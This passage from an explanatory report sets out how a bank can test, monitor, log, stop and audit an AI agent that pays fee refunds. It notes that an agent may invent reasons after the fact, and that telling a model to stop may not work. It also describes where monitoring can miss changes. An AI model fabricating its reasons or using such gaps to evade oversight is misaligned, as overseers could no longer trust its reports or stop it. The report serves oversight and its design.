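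The bank therefore has to build these tests deliberately, from old files and with help from staff who work with vulnerable customers. IMDA recommends running agents repeatedly on varied data, with small changes to the cases, to find rare but seriously harmful behaviour. If the agent correctly handles 300 different conversations of this kind, its failure rate on such conversations is probably below 1%. In live service that would mean at most one failure in 200,000 requests, or about one every two years. This estimate depends on how closely the test conversations resemble real ones, which is hard to judge for cases staff rarely see.

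For harm this serious, the bank might not accept even one failure every two years. It can reduce the risk further by sending a fixed message that never includes an address, whatever the customer has written.

### Checks during routine use

Once the agent acts alone, the bank reviews a sample of refunds instead of checking every one. With 6,000 refunds a month, it might have time to check 200 properly. A random sample would mostly contain simple cases, so it makes sense to check more of the risky ones. These could include long conversations, repeated claims by one customer, and fee types that the agent has only recently begun to handle.

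Suppose 600 of the 6,000 refunds are risky in this sense. Staff check 100 of those and 100 of the other 5,400, and find six errors among the risky refunds and one among the ordinary ones. The raw error rate in the sample is 3.5%, but this overstates the problem because risky refunds make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the total. The bank should weight each rate by its share of all refunds:

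0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.5%

That is about 90 wrong refunds a month. Checking 200 at random would have found about three errors on average. The weighted sample found seven, which gives staff more than twice as many mistakes to learn from. The ordinary refunds still need a random sample, because the bank may be wrong about which cases are risky. One error in a month's sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, so the bank should combine several months before drawing conclusions about the ordinary refunds.

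As in a trial, the sample has to include conversations that ended with neither a refund nor a handover to staff, because some of those customers may have given up.

#### Reversals, complaints and differences between customers

Counts of reversed decisions and complaints cover every case, but they take time to arrive and miss customers who don't notice an error. Reversals are especially weak evidence here, because few banks would try to recover a £40 refund from a customer who wasn't owed it. Complaints are more useful if the bank knows the normal level. If refunds usually lead to 12 complaints a month, chance alone will produce 20 or more in a month about once in four years, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for investigating.

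FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, also includes regular checks for errors and bias among its practices. FINRA offers these practices for firms to consider and does not add new duties. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the 2026 report was the first of the annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents.

Because the agent never refuses a refund, unfair treatment will mostly show up as waiting. Suppose 400 customers aged over 75 ask for a refund each month, and the agent immediately pays 66% of them, compared with 75% of all customers who ask. That nine-point gap is about four times the normal random variation for a group of that size. Older customers may have more complicated requests, or the agent may fail to understand how they describe them, which is plausible given that a τ-bench agent did worse with people aged 55 and over.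 Reading 50 of the escalated conversations should show which explanation is right.

Software can watch for other signs as they happen. IMDA suggests alerts for unauthorised access attempts or too many repeated calls to the same tool. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should pause the agent until a person has looked. According to Rajah & Tann's account of the case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy requires a person to approve any command its monitor finds suspicious, even if the user approved that command in advance. The bank could likewise withdraw the agent's authority over a single refund when, say, ten accounts send the same message within an hour.

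#### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier's update can change results without setting off any alert. Aldridge and Krawciw give the example of a hedge fund that relies on another company's language model. After an update, the data feed, the model and the trading program may each work properly while the system's overall results change. At the bank, a new model might classify "I was in hospital" as a reason to refund, where the old one classified it as a sign of hardship and referred the case to a person.

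The bank should keep a fixed set of cases and run both the current model and the new one on it before switching. On a set of 600 ordinary requests and the 300 severe ones, the new model might decide 24 cases differently, and an expert can read all 24 in a day. A model that is better on average may still be worse at recognising when to stop. Arora and colleagues recommend that such retests cover the limits of the agent's authority and the conditions for escalation as well as its accuracy.

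This works only if the supplier announces changes and lets the bank stay on the old version for a while. IMDA advises firms to agree security and performance guarantees in the contract, and to narrow the agent's job or find another product if the supplier can't offer enough control. As a backup, the bank can run the same 50 cases every morning. If an unannounced update changes 5% of decisions, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will change. If it changes only 1%, the chance is about 39%. Small shifts could therefore take several days of comparison to confirm, or go unnoticed if the 50 include no cases of the affected kind. Agents' decisions also vary a little from run to run, so the bank needs to know how many of the 50 normally change when nothing else has changed.

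The bank also needs to retest the agent after making changes of its own. If it introduces a new overdraft fee in April, a decision that was correct in March may now be wrong, even though the model is the same.

### What the log must hold

In August a customer asks why she got £12 back in March when the bank had charged her £36. To answer, the bank has to reconstruct a decision that no employee saw. FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. These logs help, but they don't show what the agent found in the bank's records.

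| What to record | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages and the agent's replies | To see what she asked for and what the agent promised |
| The records the agent opened, with their contents at that moment | The ledger may have changed since March |
| The versions of the model, instructions, fee policy and mandate | To find other decisions made under the same conditions |
| The action the agent requested and the rule it relied on | To separate a bad decision from a payment fault |
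| The result of each limit check | To confirm that the controls worked |
| The payment reference, amount and time | To confirm what actually happened |
| Anyone who approved, changed or stopped the action | To know whom to ask |

SAFR has a similar record, called the "governance envelope". Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that this record is made before the agent acts and sets out what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Recording reasons beforehand is useful because an agent can invent them afterwards. Even so, the recorded reasons may not be the true cause of the agent's decision, so an investigator should give more weight to the records the agent opened and the checks it passed.

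Code outside the agent should write the log and block any refund it can't record. Otherwise, the refunds that go wrong during a system failure may be the ones missing from the log. The bank can test the log each month by asking someone to explain ten old refunds using only the log.

Complete logs hold customers' accounts of illness, debt and family trouble, so the bank has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. IMDA warns that agents produce so many log entries that firms struggle to find the important ones. It advises firms to give priority to high-risk activities such as payments and changes to records.

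### Stopping the agent and coping without it

Agents can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that agentic AI brings new risks mainly because of "the ability for something to be done at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025). At 300 refunds a day, including weekends, a fault that begins on Friday evening could affect several hundred customers by Monday.

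The bank should therefore agree in advance what should stop the agent. Any payment outside the limits should stop it at once, because the code was supposed to make that impossible. A single serious failure involving a customer at risk should also stop it at once. The bank might instead return the agent to the second stage, in which staff approve each refund, if the error rate in the monthly sample exceeds 3% or there is an unexplained change in the morning test.

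FINRA's oversight report for 2027 recommends clear authority to shut an agent down, according to Almazora. In practice, more people should be able to stop the agent than to restart it. Any team leader on duty could stop it without asking permission, but only the owner could restart it, with compliance's agreement. A needless stop delays some refunds for a few hours, whereas a fault may run all night if the team leader has to find a director first.

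The bank has to stop the agent by using code to remove its access, since telling the model to stop might not work. It also has to decide what happens to conversations already under way. If a customer has just read that her £40 is coming, someone needs to make sure she receives it.

#### Enough staff to take over

At 12 minutes each, 300 refunds a day take 60 hours of work, which requires nearly nine people working seven productive hours each. If the bank has kept only three trained people free, they can handle 105 refunds a day. The backlog grows by 195 a day and reaches 1,950 after ten working days. A bank facing that backlog will be reluctant to stop the agent even when it should.

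The bank can avoid this by training people in other teams and giving each of them a few eligible requests every week to keep them in practice. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic knowledge of their work as agents take over simple tasks, which new employees also learn from. The weekly requests also let the bank keep comparing the agent's decisions with those of staff.

For small fees, a cheaper emergency measure is possible: the bank could automatically pay every request of up to £40 for two or three days. Even if the 100 requests that normally go to staff each day were all undeserved, paying them would cost at most £4,000 a day. The bank would have to stop before word spread, and it should still send anyone who mentions fraud or hardship to a member of staff.

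### Finding every affected customer

Suppose an update in May causes the agent to refund only the latest of several linked fees. The bank notices after 12 working days, by which time the agent has made 3,600 refunds. Twenty customers have complained. If only one affected customer in 20 complains, the rate Cigna expected for appeals, about 400 customers were affected.

The bank should find affected customers by searching for the cause of the error rather than for complaints. With a good log, it can find every refund made by that model version to a customer with more than one linked fee. It then has to test the search by checking some of the refunds left out. If the search finds 400 affected customers and staff check 300 of the remaining 3,200 without finding another, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share missed, so up to 32 affected customers could still be missing.

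Customers who never received a refund are easy to overlook. Some may have accepted the agent's explanation that no other fee was due and ended the chat. The search has to cover these conversations too, even though they have no payment record.

The bank should then pay what it owes without asking customers to apply. It should also look for further losses, since a missing £24 may have pushed an account into overdraft and led to another charge. Where the agent paid too much, the bank would do better to let the customer keep the money, because the mistake was the bank's and recovering £40 costs more than it brings in.

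#### An appeal to someone who can change the result

Some mistakes will get past every check, so customers need a simple way to challenge a decision. IMDA recommends telling them which person to contact if they are dissatisfied. The law may require this for more serious decisions, but it is also worth doing for decisions about small fees.

The person who hears the appeal needs the full log and enough time to read it. She also needs authority to pay more than the agent could, or a customer with a valid £90 claim will have to wait for someone else to approve it. It helps if she doesn't report to the agent's owner, who may want the figures to look good. If she almost never changes a result, a second person should read some of her files, as with any other reviewer.

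Successful appeals should also become test cases. If the bank repays the customer but doesn't add her conversation to the set it uses for retesting, the next model may repeat the mistake.

### Whether the controls cost as much as the reviews

A sceptical manager might object that the bank has replaced a simple check with an expensive system of samples, tests, logs and drills. IMDA's framework doesn't estimate the cost of its controls, so a bank has to make its own calculation. At the £6 per review used earlier, checking 6,000 refunds costs £36,000 a month. The controls might cost:

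| Control | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Sampling review, 200 refunds at 30 minutes each | £2,500 |
| Monitoring, logs and retesting | £8,000 |
| Time of the owner and compliance staff | £3,000 |
| Appeals and practice shutdowns | £1,500 |
| Total | £15,000 |

The reviews would also have prevented some wrong refunds, saving about £2,200 a month if 1.5% of refunds are wrong, each mistake costs £40 and reviewers catch 60% of them. Without that saving, the bank still gains almost £19,000 a month before paying for the agent. If the staged release and the logging system cost £125,000 to set up, the bank recovers that money in about seven months.

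The result depends heavily on volume, because the total cost of reviews rises with every refund, while most of the controls cost about the same for 500 refunds a month as for 6,000. With these figures, the controls are cheaper than reviews only above roughly 2,700 refunds a month. A small building society with 500 would spend £30 on controls for each refund to avoid a £6 review. The objection is correct for that firm, which would do better to keep reviewing refunds or to pay the simplest ones by a fixed rule. It might reconsider if it had several kinds of decision to delegate, since they could share the same logs, tests and shutdown procedure.

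The comparison also slightly overstates the added cost of using the agent, because the bank would have to spend part of the £15,000 even if staff decided every refund. It would still need records, sampling, complaints monitoring and a way to repay customers. Some banks find these controls expensive because they never had them for their staff.

A greater danger is that the bank starts with all the controls and then cuts them after a quiet year. It can safely reduce some of the sampling as evidence accumulates, provided it samples more again after each change to the model. The trained staff and the morning tests are harder to defend in a budget because they seem to do nothing until the agent fails. If the bank saves money only by cutting them, it should count the delegation as a loss and return the refunds to manual review.
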